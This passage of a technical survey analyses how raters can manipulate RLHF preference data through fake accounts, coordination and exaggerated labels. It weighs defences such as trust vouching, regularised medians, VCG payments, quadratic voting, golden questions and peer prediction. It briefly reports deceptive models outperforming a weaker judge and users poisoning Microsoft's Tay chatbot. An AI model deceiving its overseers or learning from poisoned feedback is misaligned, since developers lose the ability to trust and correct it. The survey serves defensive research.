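If ten of 100 raters coordinate and β = 0.1, they can change an answer's probability in the ideal RLHF policy by a factor of up to exp(2), or about 7.4. With two answers, A and B, switching their full support from B to A can raise A's probability from 27% to 73%.

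One person with ten accounts has as much power as ten raters, and can open more accounts. Tournesol limits this by tying voting weight to trust. Users get a trust score of 1 if they confirm an email address from a domain where people cannot easily create many accounts, such as the World Health Organization's. Addresses from free providers such as Proton do not qualify.

Other users can earn trust if trusted users vouch for them. Someone who vouches for v people passes on 0.8/(5 + v) of their own trust to each. A user with a trust score of 1 who vouches for a hundred fake accounts therefore gives them 0.76 in total. The fake accounts can vouch for more accounts, but Hoang and colleagues prove that a user's vouches add at most four times that user's own trust to the whole network.

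Tournesol's users wanted untrusted people to have some influence, so the pipeline raises low weights. On any one video, it adds at most 2 plus a tenth of the trusted weight. If the trusted weight is 30, unverified accounts share at most 5, however many there are. At L = 0.1, this can still move the score by 0.5 before conversion to the displayed scale, or almost 50 displayed points in the worst case. An attacker with thousands of accounts also takes most of this weight from honest newcomers.

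Identity checks of this kind favour people with the right email address or acquaintances. They also can't stop verified people from working together. Hoang and colleagues cite reports that disinformation groups infiltrated Community Notes, X's system for having users rate notes that add context to posts.

### Strong objections from a minority

Any cap that stops a liar also limits an honest rater with an important objection. Suppose twenty raters give a medical answer a score of 2, and a doctor who spots a dangerous error gives it −10. The mean falls from 2 to 1.43, but the regularised median with L = 0.1 falls only to 1.9, the same as if she had given the answer a 1.

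In the ideal RLHF policy with k = 100 and β = 0.1, one rater who changes her score for an answer from 1 to 0 lowers that answer's odds against the others by only about 10%. A developer could raise L or lower β, but either change would also give liars more influence. In simulations by Hoang and colleagues, a small L made scores more robust to untrustworthy users, while a larger L made them more accurate when most users were trustworthy. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no Lipschitz resilient rule can guarantee that it recovers preferences shared by most of the active raters.

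Tournesol gives objections extra force by aiming for the 20th percentile of users' scores instead of the median, so about a fifth of the voting weight lies below the result. An objector then pulls a score down four times as hard as a supporter pulls it up. The formula in *Solidago* reverses these two forces, which would favour divisive videos, but the text makes clear that objections are meant to have more force.

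Suppose seven users with a weight of 1 give a video a score of 1 and three give it −1, all without uncertainty. The regularised median is 0.4, which Tournesol would display as 37. Targeting the 20th percentile instead of the median lowers the score to −0.125, displayed as −12. This protects people who find a popular video harmful, but three users who only pretend to find it harmful can lower its score by the same amount.

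## Payments and fixed budgets of influence

Charging people for influence can separate those who find a video harmful from those who only pretend to, because a pretender would have to pay more than the result is worth to them.

### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment

Suppose three groups of customers must choose one fine-tuned model, X or Y, to share. The table shows what each model is worth to each group, in thousands of dollars.

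| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 3 |

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism selects the option with the highest total reported value and charges each participant for the loss their report causes the others. With honest reports, X wins by 10 to 7. Without group 1, the other two groups would have got Y, which is worth a total of 7 to them, so group 1 pays 7 and has a net gain of 3. Groups 2 and 3 pay nothing, because X would still have won if either one had been absent.

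If group 2 claims that Y is worth 11 to it, Y wins by 14 to 10. Without group 2, X would have won, and the other groups would have received a total value of 10 instead of 3. Group 2 therefore pays the difference, 7, for something worth 4 to it. Group 1 can't gain by understating its value either. If it claimed 8, X would still win and the price would still be 7, because the price depends only on what the others report.

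In general, let vⱼ(a) be the value participant j reports for option a, and let a* be the selected option. Participant i pays

max over a of Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a*)

If uᵢ is participant i's true value, what remains after the payment is

uᵢ(a*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a*) − max over a of Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a)

Participant i cannot affect the last term. The first two add up to everyone's value for a*, counting i's true value and the others' reports. If i is honest, the mechanism chooses a* to maximize this sum, so no lie can raise it. The proof works for any last term that does not depend on i's report (lecture notes, *Mechanisms with Payments*). Clarke's version, used here, also ensures that the mechanism never pays anyone, and that honest participants never lose if no option has a negative value for them.

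Intensities matter because the options on each participant's menu now have prices. Group 2 can have Y for 7 or X for nothing. It prefers Y, but not by enough to pay 7. A group with the same ranking that valued Y at 8 would buy it. On a menu without prices, both groups would take Y. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply, because preferences over the results are now restricted. A result includes a payment, and everyone's utility is the value of the selected option minus that payment, which economists call quasi-linear utility.

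### Roberts' theorem

Payments make some rules that use intensities truthful, but not all of them. Roberts proved in 1979 how far they can go when these conditions hold:

- there are at least three options, each of which can win;
- each participant may attach any number to any option, independently of the other numbers;
- the rule does not use chance.

If payments make such a rule truthful, the rule must select the option a with the highest value of

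c(a) + w₁v₁(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a)

The weights w are fixed, non-negative and not all zero, and c(a) is a fixed bonus or penalty for each option, which a developer could use to favour a more cautious model. These rules, which economists call affine maximisers, use the same weighted sum as Harsanyi's formula. A dictatorship puts all the weight on one participant. A version of the VCG payment makes any affine maximiser with positive weights truthful.

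Roberts' theorem rules out selecting the option that is best for the worst-off participant, which is the goal of MaxMin-RLHF.

- If Ann values A at 1 and B at 0, the worst-off person gets 1 under A and 0 under B, so the rule selects A.
- If Ann values A at 12 and B at 10, the worst-off person gets 3 under A and 4 under B, so the rule selects B.

In the first case Ann prefers A by 1, so she will accept A only if it costs her at most 1 more than B. In the second she prefers A by 2, so she will accept B only if A costs her at least 2 more. Ben's report is the same in both cases, so Ann must face the same prices, but no prices meet both requirements.

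### Fine-tuning one model for several principals

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply an affine maximiser to RLHF. Their principals are groups, such as departments of a company, that share one model. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The provider then looks for the model θ with the highest value of

w₁v₁(θ) + … + wₙvₙ(θ) − D(θ)

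where wᵢ is the number of members in group i, vᵢ(θ) is the average reward that its reward model gives to the outputs of θ, and D(θ) is a penalty for moving away from the initial model. All rewards are non-negative, and the provider scales each group's rewards so that either the highest reward or the sum of all rewards is 1.

Without payments, a group can gain by exaggerating even on this common scale. Sun and colleagues prove that if a group prefers some outputs to others and gives a positive reward to the one it likes least, it can do better by reporting a lower reward for that output, whatever the other groups report. They also give a condition under which a group can gain by lying when its lowest reward is already 0, and argue that this condition nearly always holds.

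To calculate group i's payment, the provider also trains a model without that group's report. The group pays the amount by which its report lowers the objective for everyone else, including the penalty D. Proposition 4.4 states that each group then does best by honestly reporting both its size and its reward model, and that no honest group has negative utility. Under the usual KL penalty, any other payment rule that makes honest reporting optimal differs from this one only by an amount that does not depend on the group's own report.

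Sun and colleagues tested the payment with the language model Llama-2-7B. One group wanted harmless answers and the other humorous ones, and the groups had 3 and 7 members, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. The researchers trained a model for each goal, blended the two models' weights in different proportions, and let the rule pick the best blend. The harmlessness group could overstate its size or report a reward model that subtracted part of the humour score, as if its members disliked humour. Either lie could get the group a model it valued more, but its payment then rose by at least as much as the value it gained, so honesty was optimal in every case.

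Sun and colleagues also simulated three groups using reward scores that other researchers had published. In one case, group 1 had four members who wanted helpful answers, another group had five who wanted harmlessness, and the third had three who wanted humour. The payments in this table are the differences between the values and utilities that Sun and colleagues report.

| Size that group 1 claims | Value to group 1 | Payment | Utility of group 1 | Total value to all groups |
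|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (true) | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 6 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

Claiming six members changes nothing, because the provider has a limited set of models and still chooses the same one. Without payments, group 1 would claim 12 members and nearly quadruple the value it gets, while the other two groups would get nothing.

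All the groups in these experiments are reward models with reporting strategies that the researchers chose. The results confirm that the formula works as the proof predicts, but they are not evidence of how companies would behave.

The guarantee weakens if the provider uses a noisy version of a group's reward model. If the error is at most ε for every output, a group with wᵢ members can gain at most 2wᵢε by lying about its rewards. For example, a group of ten with an error of at most 0.01 can gain at most 0.2, or 0.02 per member.

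The payments are also expensive to compute, because each one requires training another model without the group in question. With ten groups, the provider would need eleven training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts:

- *Use checkpoints saved during the main run.* This needs no extra training, but the checkpoints depend on all the reports, so honesty is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.
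- *Stop the extra runs early.* Honesty remains optimal, but the provider may end up owing money to some groups.

### Advertisers who bid on a reply

*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) applies payments to single replies instead of whole models. In its example, a user asks how to learn an instrument online, and a music school and an instrument shop both want the reply to mention them. The platform uses the RLHF objective with the advertisers' total reward in place of the raters'. The reference model represents the user's interests, and τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model.

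Soumalias and colleagues reject the ordinary VCG mechanism because it requires the exact optimum over all possible replies, which is too hard to compute. If the platform settles for an approximate optimum, honesty may no longer be the best strategy. Their own mechanism, MOSAIC, works with a short list of replies:

1. A language model writes M candidate replies. Its prompt can include short factual descriptions of the advertisers.
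2. Each advertiser reports a reward for each candidate.
3. The platform draws one candidate. The chances rise exponentially with the total reported reward divided by τ, and the platform adjusts them for how likely the reference model would have been to write each reply.

Let q(y) be the chance of reply y if advertiser i did not take part. The payment leaves an honest advertiser with an expected utility of

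τ log(Σ q(y) exp(rᵢ(y)/τ))

where the sum runs over the candidates. This is also what an advertiser would have left under an affine maximiser with Clarke's payment if the M candidates were the only possible replies. The optimum over such a short list is easy to compute exactly, so the objection to VCG disappears.

Suppose τ is 1 and there are two candidates. One mentions the music school and would have a 20% chance of being chosen without the school's report. The school values that candidate at 2 and the other at 0.

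| Reward the school reports for a mention | Chance of a mention | Payment | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| 2 (true) | 65% | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 93% | 1.27 | 0.60 |

Soumalias and colleagues ran MOSAIC on 50 queries, each with 25 random seeds and two invented advertisers, using Llama-2-7B-chat as the reference model. With 20 candidates, its replies were nearly as probable under the ideal policy as replies drawn from that policy would be, by the researchers' estimate. Using the descriptions of the advertisers, four candidates gave better results by this measure than 20 did without them, because the reference model rarely mentions a brand unprompted. The whole procedure took about as much computing time as five ordinary queries.

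The advertisers' rewards in these experiments came from comparing the reply's probability under two versions of the model, one of which was instructed to advertise, so the revenue figures are not estimates of what real companies would pay.

MOSAIC guarantees a non-negative expected utility to an honest advertiser who gives no candidate reply a negative reward. It cannot guarantee that everyone avoids a negative utility, because an advertiser who stays out can still be harmed by a reply that favours a rival. The user reports no preferences and is protected only by the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

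Both methods require participants to supply a reward for each output. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux et al., 2025) requires only pairwise comparisons. Its method chooses informative pairs, fits each participant's preferences with a Bradley–Terry model, and computes VCG payments from the fitted values. The most anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to d/√K, where d is the number of features and K is the number of comparisons per participant, so quadrupling K halves this limit. The paper tests the method on a simulated electricity market that pays households to shift their consumption. The method would suit raters better than a form that asks for dollar values, but it still requires participants' utilities to be quasi-linear.

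### Objections to payments

The VCG mechanism maximises total willingness to pay, which is the same as total welfare only if a dollar is worth the same to everyone. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) observe in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that willingness to pay is hard to link to utility when people's wealth differs. If a dollar matters twice as much to groups 2 and 3 as to group 1, model Y is worth 14 in group 1's units and X is worth only 10, but X still wins. Each group still does best by reporting honestly, so the payments don't correct this. The provider could double the weights of groups 2 and 3, but it would need to know their wealth from a source other than their own reports. A group with only 5 to spend cannot honestly report a value of 10 if it might have to pay 7.

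Participants can also profit by lying together. If groups 2 and 3 each claim that Y is worth 11 to them, Y wins by 22 to 10. Y would still have won with only one of them, so neither pays anything. Group 2 can do this alone if it can register twice and claim 11 each time.

The provider also cannot simply return the money. Suppose it splits group 1's payment of 7 equally between groups 2 and 3, so each gets 3.50. Group 2 can then raise its claim for Y from 4 to 6. X still wins, by 10 to 9, but group 1 now pays 9 and group 2 gets 4.50. To keep everyone honest, the provider must keep the money or give it to somebody whose reports are not counted.

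The payments also don't depend on the cost of training. If all the groups want the same model, nobody pays anything. The provider could add a fixed fee without changing the groups' incentive to report honestly, but groups that get little from the model would then lose by taking part. Sun and colleagues prove that if honest groups must never lose by taking part, in some situations the provider can charge a group almost nothing beyond the VCG payment.

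Raters normally get paid, but a developer could deduct the VCG payment from a fixed wage, and honesty would remain optimal. It is harder to get a meaningful value from a rater who never uses the model. If its answers are worth nothing to her, every report is equally good for her. Paying raters for accurate labels serves a different purpose, which is to give them a reason to take care.

### Quadratic voting

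Some of these problems disappear if participants pay with credits that have no use outside the vote. In quadratic voting, v votes on a question cost v² credits.

Suppose a rater gains u if her side wins, each vote raises its chance of winning by k, and a credit is worth λ to her. She then chooses v to maximise

kuv − λv²

The derivative is ku − 2λv, so her best number of votes is

v = ku/(2λ)

Her votes are proportional to u because each additional vote costs more than the last. If every vote cost one credit, she would buy either none or as many as she could. If k and λ are the same for everyone, the side with the larger total gain gets more votes.

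A fixed allowance of credits does not make λ the same for everyone. When credits have no outside use, their value to a rater depends on what else she could do with them in the same vote. A rater who cares about many questions values each credit highly, while one who cares little about any question spends hers on minor preferences. If both spend their whole allowance, their squared votes add up to the same total.

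Suppose Ann and Ben each have 100 credits for two queries. A positive number means that they prefer the first answer.

| | Query 1 | Query 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's true gap | 3 | 4 |
| Ben's true gap | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| Ann's votes | 6 | 8 |
| Ben's votes | −8 | 6 |
| Total votes | −2 | 14 |

Ann and Ben each divide their votes in proportion to their own gaps. The second answer wins query 1, even though Ann cares almost four times as much about it as Ben does. If credits had the same value to both, Ann would spend 25 times as many as Ben. Credits therefore show which queries matter most to each rater, but not which raters care most overall. They have the same effect as rescaling every rater's weights to the same length.

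Quadratic voting is not strategy-proof either. The formula assumes that a vote has the same chance of mattering on every query. If Ann knows that Ben will support the first answer to query 2, she can spend all her credits on query 1. Her ten votes beat Ben's eight, and she gets the answer she wants to both queries.

### Quotas across many decisions

A developer can ration strong reports instead of charging for them. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) prove that with enough similar decisions, rationing can bring the result close to efficient without money.

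In their example, two people decide between a and b. The difference in value between the two options is −2, −1, 1 or 2 for each person, with equal probability, and the aim is to select the option with the higher total value. If they face only one such decision, they will always report 2 or −2. The best truthful and impartial rule is to hold a vote and toss a coin if they disagree, which achieves six sevenths of the possible improvement over always tossing a coin. It falls short when they disagree and one person cares more than the other.

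Now suppose they face 100 such decisions, and each person must report each of the four numbers exactly 25 times. Ann's gap is 2 on one decision and 1 on another, and she has one strong and one mild report left. If Ben is equally likely to report any of the four numbers, a strong report gets Ann her way 87.5% of the time and a mild one 62.5% of the time.

| Where Ann uses the strong report | Expected gain |
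|---|---|
| On the decision with a gap of 2 | 0.875 × 2 + 0.625 × 1 = 2.375 |
| On the decision with a gap of 1 | 0.625 × 2 + 0.875 × 1 = 2.125 |

Ann does better by using the strong report where she cares more. Jackson and Sonnenschein credit the idea partly to Alessandra Casella's storable votes, which people can save for decisions that matter more to them.

The quota forces some lies, because Ann's true gaps will rarely fall into four equal parts. With four decisions, she has to misreport 32% of them on average. This falls to about 7% with 100 decisions and 0.7% with 10,000. As the number of decisions grows, the results approach those of the efficient rule, and the gain from any joint lie approaches zero. With more than two participants, the rule needs adjustments. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected a bound on the number of lies,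 but the share of lies still approaches zero.

This is consistent with Kikuchi and Koriyama's theorem that any efficient rule that makes honesty optimal is dictatorial. Jackson and Sonnenschein's rule only approaches efficiency, and it relies on having many decisions. It also makes honesty optimal only for someone with suitable beliefs about the others, so it is not strategy-proof.

The proof makes several demands on what the developer knows and on how preferences arise:

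- *The developer must know how often each participant holds each preference.* If a rater has a strong preference on 30 of 100 items but the quota requires 50 strong reports, she has to overstate 20 mild ones.
- *Preferences must be independent between participants.* If Ann can tell that Ben will agree with her on an item, she can use a mild report there and save the strong one for an item on which they might disagree.
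- *Preferences must be independent between decisions, and utilities must add up across them.* A rater who wants two answers to match doesn't meet this condition.

A developer could try this by giving a rater a batch of 100 pairs of answers and asking them to mark the better answer in each pair and call exactly 50 of the differences large. Assigning pairs to batches at random would make the batches similar, so they could all use the same quota. The developer could set that quota using labels from people who have no stake in the model. None of the RLHF studies discussed so far tests such a quota on raters.

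Two of the conditions would be hard to meet. Raters who compare the same answers often agree for the same reasons, such as an obvious error in one of them, so their preferences are not independent. A strategic rater would label the difference as small in these cases and save the strong labels for disputed matters of taste. The reward model would then learn to give errors little weight. The labels also train a single reward model that generalises between items, so the items are not separate decisions. Like credits, a common quota does not show when some raters care more about everything than others do.

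### Choices that cost the chooser something

People may also be honest because a choice that misrepresents their preferences directly leaves them worse off. Fickinger and colleagues study this in multi-principal assistance games, in which a robot serves several people but doesn't know their preferences at first. It watches each person act and then does what it believes is best for the group.

If people lose nothing by the actions they demonstrate, learning from demonstrations is as easy to manipulate as an average of scores. A common method makes the robot's behaviour match the demonstrations' average on certain features. A strategic person can therefore use the formula for manipulating an average, r = nx − S, with features in place of scores. If she can't demonstrate the exact result, she can demonstrate the closest behaviour possible. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can find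 this demonstration quickly.

Now suppose three people each cook one of three soups for their own lunch. The robot then makes the most popular soup for everyone's dinner and settles ties by a fair draw. Ann values soups A, B and C at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. One of the other two people cooks B and the other cooks C.

| Ann cooks | Lunch | Expected dinner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
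| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

If only dinner counted, Ann would cook B. Because she also has to eat what she cooks, she is better off cooking A. But someone who is almost indifferent between A and B loses little by lying. If Ann valued the soups at 0.46, 0.44 and 0.1, cooking B would give her 0.88, while cooking A would give her 0.79.

Fickinger and colleagues calculate how often people can gain from such lies in this kind of vote, when each person's three values add up to 1. Without a lunch, a third of all possible preferences give their holder a reason to lie in some situation. If lunch counts as much as dinner, only a ninth do. The earlier *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) instead states that the lunch removes the reason to lie for a ninth of preferences, which would leave two ninths. A direct calculation supports the later paper's figure of one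 ninth remaining.

Lying never pays if people's own choices matter enough. Let β be the weight of a person's own choice relative to the robot's, M the most they can gain from the robot, and γ the gap between their best and second-best choices. A false choice costs at least βγ and gains at most M, so honesty is optimal if

β > M/γ

The later paper defines M as the highest reward for a single step. If the robot acts for T steps, someone can gain up to TM by lying, so β has to be larger than TM/γ.

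Honest choices reveal a person's favourite but not how strongly they prefer it. The earlier paper shows that if the robot learns only from honest choices of favourites, it can keep losing welfare in every later round. The paper fixes this by letting people choose repeatedly, but never the same option twice, so that they gradually reveal their whole ranking. With m options, the best possible welfare is at most √(m log m) times what the robot achieves, up to a constant factor. This method uses only rankings, so it ignores intensities.

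Chatbot users who compare two replies and then use the one they pick are in a similar position to the cooks. A false choice leaves them with a worse reply, and has only a tiny effect on the next model if there are many users. But the prospect of a worse reply deters only people who need a good one. Fickinger and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its users on Twitter in 2016. Pranksters who wanted offensive replies took less than a day to teach it to make racist remarks.

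## Checking raters against reference items and each other

Raters give false labels for two reasons. Some want their pay for as little work as possible, and others want to change what the model does. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, study the first kind of rater. In their model, a rater reads a pair of answers carefully with some probability and otherwise picks one at random. They contrast these raters with those in Hao and Duan's model, who misreport their preferences to pull the result towards their own view.

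Most methods for checking raters are designed to catch those who label at random, who are easy to detect because their labels are unrelated to the answers. A rater who wants to steer the model is harder to detect because they read carefully and choose which labels to falsify.

### Items with known answers

The simplest check is to mix in items whose answers the developer already knows, often called golden questions, and pay a bonus to raters who get enough of them right. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) work out how reliable such a bonus can be. If a rater's effort were fixed at a level clearly above the pass mark, the effect of luck would shrink exponentially with the number of questions n. But a rater who knows the test is accurate can cut their effort until they only just pass, where luck still matters. The variance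 of the result then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a little under 60%.

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that golden questions need near-certain answers and must look like ordinary items. To find candidates, they take the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model matched the human label for over 90% of the tenth of pairs on which it was most certain.

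They tested such golden questions on 90 annotators from the online platform Prolific, and compared them with items that told the annotator which option to select. Annotators who got every golden question right were more accurate on the other items than those who missed one, and this gap was larger than the gap between those who passed and failed the instructed items. Golden questions are therefore better at telling careful annotators from careless ones. Comparing annotators who passed with those who failed doesn't show that the questions made anyone more careful.

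A rater who wants to steer the model can easily pass golden questions, because she has little reason to lie when one answer is plainly better. She gains more by lying about contested pairs, where a few labels can change the majority. Those pairs make poor golden questions because they would test whether raters share the developer's opinions.

### Agreement with an expert and with oneself

Another option is to have an expert label some of the same pairs. Let η be the probability that a rater is careful, p the probability that she picks A when careful, and q the probability that the expert picks A. In the model by Liu, Wang and colleagues, the two agree with probability

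½ + 2η(p − ½)(q − ½)

Instead, they propose showing the rater some pairs twice and checking whether she repeats her label. The table shows both checks for pairs where the expert picks A 90% of the time, assuming each label is an independent draw.

| Rater | Agrees with the expert | Repeats her own label |
|---|---|---|
| Always prefers A | 90% | 100% |
| Prefers A 73% of the time | 68% | 61% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |
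| Always prefers B | 10% | 100% |

The expert check ranks an honest rater who always disagrees with the expert below one who answers at random. It also takes a lot of work. On three of the four datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, a developer would need to inspect 100 to 500 labels per rater, even if they knew exactly how the population divides on each pair.

The repeat check treats the two firm raters alike, but it can't detect steering, because a rater who prefers A and always labels B also repeats her label every time. A rater with a weak preference can raise her consistency from 61% to 100% by always picking A, so a bonus for consistency encourages the same exaggeration that pooled RLHF already rewards. Liu, Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that careful raters seldom change a label, whereas the Bradley–Terry model relies on raters changing their labels when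 their preferences are weak.

### Peer prediction

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which scores a rater by how well her report predicts another rater's report. The method needs neither known answers nor an expert's labels.

Paying raters just for agreeing with each other would not work. Suppose a fifth of answers contain an error, and raters notice the error in 60% of faulty answers but think they see one in 10% of sound answers. A rater who thinks she sees an error should then expect a second rater to see one 40% of the time. If she only wanted to agree, she would report no error, because that matches the second rater 60% of the time.

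Peer prediction corrects for how common each report is. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use the score

ln P(peer's report | rater's report) − ln P(peer's report)

In the example, raters report an error 20% of the time overall and 15% of the time when the other rater sees none. These rates give the following scores.

| | Peer reports an error | Peer reports none |
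|---|---|---|
| Rater reports an error | ln(0.40/0.20) = 0.69 | ln(0.60/0.80) = −0.29 |
| Rater reports none | ln(0.15/0.20) = −0.29 | ln(0.85/0.80) = 0.06 |

If the peer is honest, the rater can expect these scores:

| | Reports an error | Reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Rater saw an error | 0.10 | −0.08 |
| Rater saw none | −0.14 | 0.01 |

In both rows, raters get the highest expected score by reporting honestly. A rater can't affect the second term of the formula. The first term is a logarithmic scoring rule, whose expected value is highest when its probabilities match the rater's real beliefs, and an honest report selects those probabilities.

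Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that it is each rater's best choice if the others are honest. It is not a dominant strategy, which would be best whatever the others do. If the peer reports an error in every answer, the rater scores 0.69 for doing the same and −0.29 for reporting none, no matter what she saw. When both report an error in every answer, each scores about 25 times the honest average of 0.028 per answer. Never reporting an error is also an equilibrium and scores 0.06, which is still more than honesty, but the labels contain no information in either case.

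Qiu and colleagues avoid this by taking the probabilities from separate experts, whom they also score for accurate predictions. If raters flag everything, an expert who knows this predicts every flag with certainty, so both terms are ln 1 and everyone scores 0. Qiu and colleagues prove that no equilibrium has a higher average payoff than the honest one, but others can match it. For example, if all raters swapped the two labels, they would score as much as honest raters once the experts had adjusted their predictions.

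Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that such guarantees concern the expected score, while payments in practice are often not proportional to the score. In the example, a developer might pay a fixed bonus for any positive score. Only agreement produces a positive score, so a rater who saw an error has a 40% chance of the bonus if she reports it and a 60% chance if she doesn't. Zhang and colleagues want honesty to be a rater's best strategy under any payment that rises with the score. They find that no earlier mechanism naturally achieves this without strong assumptions, and they offer one that does when a rater's observation can take only two values, such as error or no error.

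### The Bayesian truth serum

The developer has to know the probabilities in the table, or find an expert who does. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, asks the raters instead. Each rater gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. One part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The other part is

ln(actual share who gave this answer / average predicted share)

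where the average is a geometric mean. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted, even if only a minority gave it.

In the example, raters who see an error predict that 40% will report one, and the rest predict 15%. If the answer is faulty, 60% report an error while the average prediction is 27%, so reporting an error scores 0.80 and reporting none scores −0.54. If the answer is sound, reporting an error scores −0.50 and reporting none scores 0.09. A rater who sees an error thinks there is a 60% chance that the answer is faulty, so she expects to score 0.28 if she reports it and −0.29 if she doesn't.

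The truth serum still relies on the other raters being honest. It also assumes a large group whose members would draw the same conclusions from the same observations, and it doubles the number of questions each rater must answer.

### Language models as participants

Qiu and colleagues apply peer prediction to language models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model that malicious fine-tuning had made less truthful, using 120,000 pairs of answers with high and low peer prediction scores. The training recovered most of the lost truthfulness, although the expert that supplied the probabilities had only 135 million parameters. The method worked better than training on verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter judge.

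In evaluations, a judge did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. These tests measured accuracy on questions with correct answers, so they provide little evidence about matters of taste.

The theorem behind the method assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related. Qiu and colleagues relax this assumption for large groups whose beliefs are drawn from a common distribution. For questions with two possible answers, their condition requires nearly 900 participants and as many experts to ensure, with 95% probability, that the gain from lying stays under 0.1. This figure assumes that one report can at most double or halve the probability of another, and that people's initial probabilities differ by at most a factor of two. The condition is sufficient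 but not necessary, so smaller groups may also do well.

### Changing raters' weights over time

Hao and Duan adjust raters' influence instead of their pay. Each rater reports the probability that customers will prefer the first of two answers. Customers then use the model, and the developer learns which answer they preferred. The developer multiplies each rater's weight by

1 − α × (the rater's average squared error)

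A rater who believes the probability is 70% has an expected squared error of 0.21 if she reports 0.7 and 0.30 if she reports 1. With five raters and 100 rounds, the recommended α is about 0.12. She then ends up with about three times as much weight by always reporting honestly as by always exaggerating like this.

Since the customers provide the reference, her best report doesn't depend on what other raters do. Hao and Duan also prove that the average loss compared with the best rater approaches zero over time. But their bound is loose. With 100 raters, it improves on always predicting 50% only after about 330 rounds, or more than six years of weekly updates.

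The proof that honesty is best assumes that raters want weight for its own sake. A rater who wants a particular output can build up weight with honest reports and then use it to promote that output. In Hao and Duan's simulations, each round has 50 pairs. If she reports 1 for an answer that she expects only 30% of customers to prefer, her average squared error rises by about 0.01. She loses about 0.12% of her weight by doing this, though in the last round she has nothing to lose.

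Whether the median encourages truthful reports also depends on what raters are assumed to want. Raters who want the result to be close to their own number have no reason to misreport it, but Hao and Duan's raters want to be the one whose number the developer uses. They can all report the same arbitrary number, which gives each of them an equal chance of being chosen.

### Users who compare a strong model with a weak one

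Chatbot users sometimes choose between two replies to their own question. The developer can't slip in golden questions or ask them to repeat a choice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest generating the two replies with models of unequal quality. If attentive users pick the stronger model's reply with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

½ + η(μ − ½)

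With μ = 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, and a user who chooses at random picks it 50% of the time. Cai and Li estimate how attentiveness varies across users, then rank the users and drop the labels of those who seem least attentive.

They tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each. The attentive choices came from a reward model and the rest from a coin toss. Keeping the most attentive 80% of users raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by 1 to 6 percentage points in four tests. When both replies came from the same model, filtering didn't change the win rate, because attentive users' choices then looked like coin tosses.

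No simulated user disagreed with the reward model on principle or tried to steer the result. A real user who prefers the weaker model's shorter replies half the time would look the same as one who labels at random. A user who falsified two of 50 labels would lower their rate by at most 4 points, from 74% to 70%, and would probably stay in the data.

### The bonus and the gain from steering

We can compare the two motives in the peer prediction example. Suppose the developer pays $1 per point of score, and a rater sees an error in an answer that she wants the model to keep giving. Hiding the error lowers her expected score from 0.10 to −0.08, so she loses 18 cents on average. If her label makes the model 0.1 percentage points more likely to give the answer, and that answer is worth $5 to her, lying gains her only half a cent on average, so the bonus is large enough to deter her.

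The answer might be worth $100,000 to a company whose product it recommends. The same false label would then gain the company $100, and the developer would have to pay about $545 per point to make honesty worthwhile. The developer doesn't know which raters have such a stake, so it would have to offer every rater the same terms. At that rate, an honest rater would lose $157 each time she reported an error that her peer had missed. The bonus is also unrelated to the loss a report causes others, whereas a charge for influence, such as the VCG payment, rises with that loss.

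Raters who share a goal can earn the bonus by steering the results toward it. If two employees of a company flag every answer that recommends a competitor, each earns 0.69 per answer under the fixed table whenever they are paired with each other.

The same table can penalise raters for honestly reporting a minority view. Suppose a rater recognises an insult that few people outside her community know, and expects only a 10% chance that her peer will flag it. Flagging it gives her an expected score of −0.19, and ignoring it gives 0.03. With these scores, she does better by flagging a problem only if she thinks her peer has at least a 26% chance of flagging it too. The truth serum scores her honest report more favourably if other raters underestimate how many people object, but she has to trust that they do.

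### Removing inconsistent raters

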